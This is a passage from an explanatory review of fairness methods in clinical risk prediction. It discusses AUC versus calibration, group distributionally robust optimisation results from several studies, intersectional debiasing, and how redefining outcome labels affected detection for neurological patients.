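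The study reports neither calibration nor uncertainty intervals, so it does not show whether transfer would give older mothers more trustworthy risk estimates. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the predicted risks are wrong. In one test, the researchers imitated outdated publications by reversing 10% of the outcomes at random before fitting the regression. Among African women, this would raise the apparent stillbirth rate from 2.7% to about 12%, so the adapted network's risks would probably be several times too high, yet its AUC for stillbirth was still 0.829.

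### Training for the worst-served group

Standard training minimises a model's average error over all patients, so large groups have the most influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the largest error.

Pfohl and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training on five prediction tasks, using records of 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford and two intensive-care databases. They also tried separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing the model that performed best in its worst-performing group. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

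With few exceptions, no method improved on standard training with all the data. When the researchers used group DRO with age groups to predict deaths at Stanford, AUC and calibration generally worsened, particularly for younger patients. Some methods helped particular groups. For instance, separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. But with so many comparisons, some improvements could be due to chance.

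Deciding which group is worst served is difficult because log loss, the usual measure of error, tends to be higher where the outcome is more common. In the invented cohort, a model with exactly the right risks would have a log loss of 0.42 for women of 45 and over and 0.23 for women aged 20–34. Group DRO would give the older women extra weight even though no training could improve their estimates. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjusting for this, without consistent success.

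They conclude that improving predictions for a group may require more patients from that group or data with less noise. But their datasets were large, and they note that the methods might help more with small datasets or very unequal groups.

Later results are more mixed. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) used records of 418,968 American men who had surgery for prostate cancer. Group DRO improved how well the model ranked Black patients against patients of other races, raising the c-statistic from 0.678 to 0.696, but the c-statistic for White patients fell from 0.699 to 0.693. In an earlier study of the same problem, neither balanced data nor separate models improved predictions.

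The calibration results are less encouraging. The average gap between predicted and observed survival fell from 52 to 30 percentage points for Black patients, but rose from 36 to 41 points for Asian patients. If these figures are right, the predicted probabilities are unusable for both groups. The study included 55,275 Black patients, so it provides little evidence about groups as small as the oldest mothers.

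Group DRO can overfit small groups or put nearly all the weight on a single difficult group, according to *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a study of lung scans with only five training examples of one cancer type in women. The study addresses this by moving the weights back towards equality.

Another approach corrects predictions for combinations of characteristics. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports that doing this for race, ethnicity and sex reduced calibration error within subgroups by 22% in one set of patients and 28% in another, with little change in overall performance. The study left out combinations that applied to less than 0.1% of patients.

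Better data can sometimes help without any new patients. Hoche and colleagues examined a circulatory failure model that detected only 48% of cases among neurological patients. They traced this to the definition of circulatory failure, which relied partly on low blood pressure. The definition did not suit neurological patients because doctors often keep their blood pressure high with drugs. Raising the blood pressure limit for these patients increased detection to 63%, but it slightly worsened results for respiratory patients. Recalibrating the scores and training separate models had not helped.
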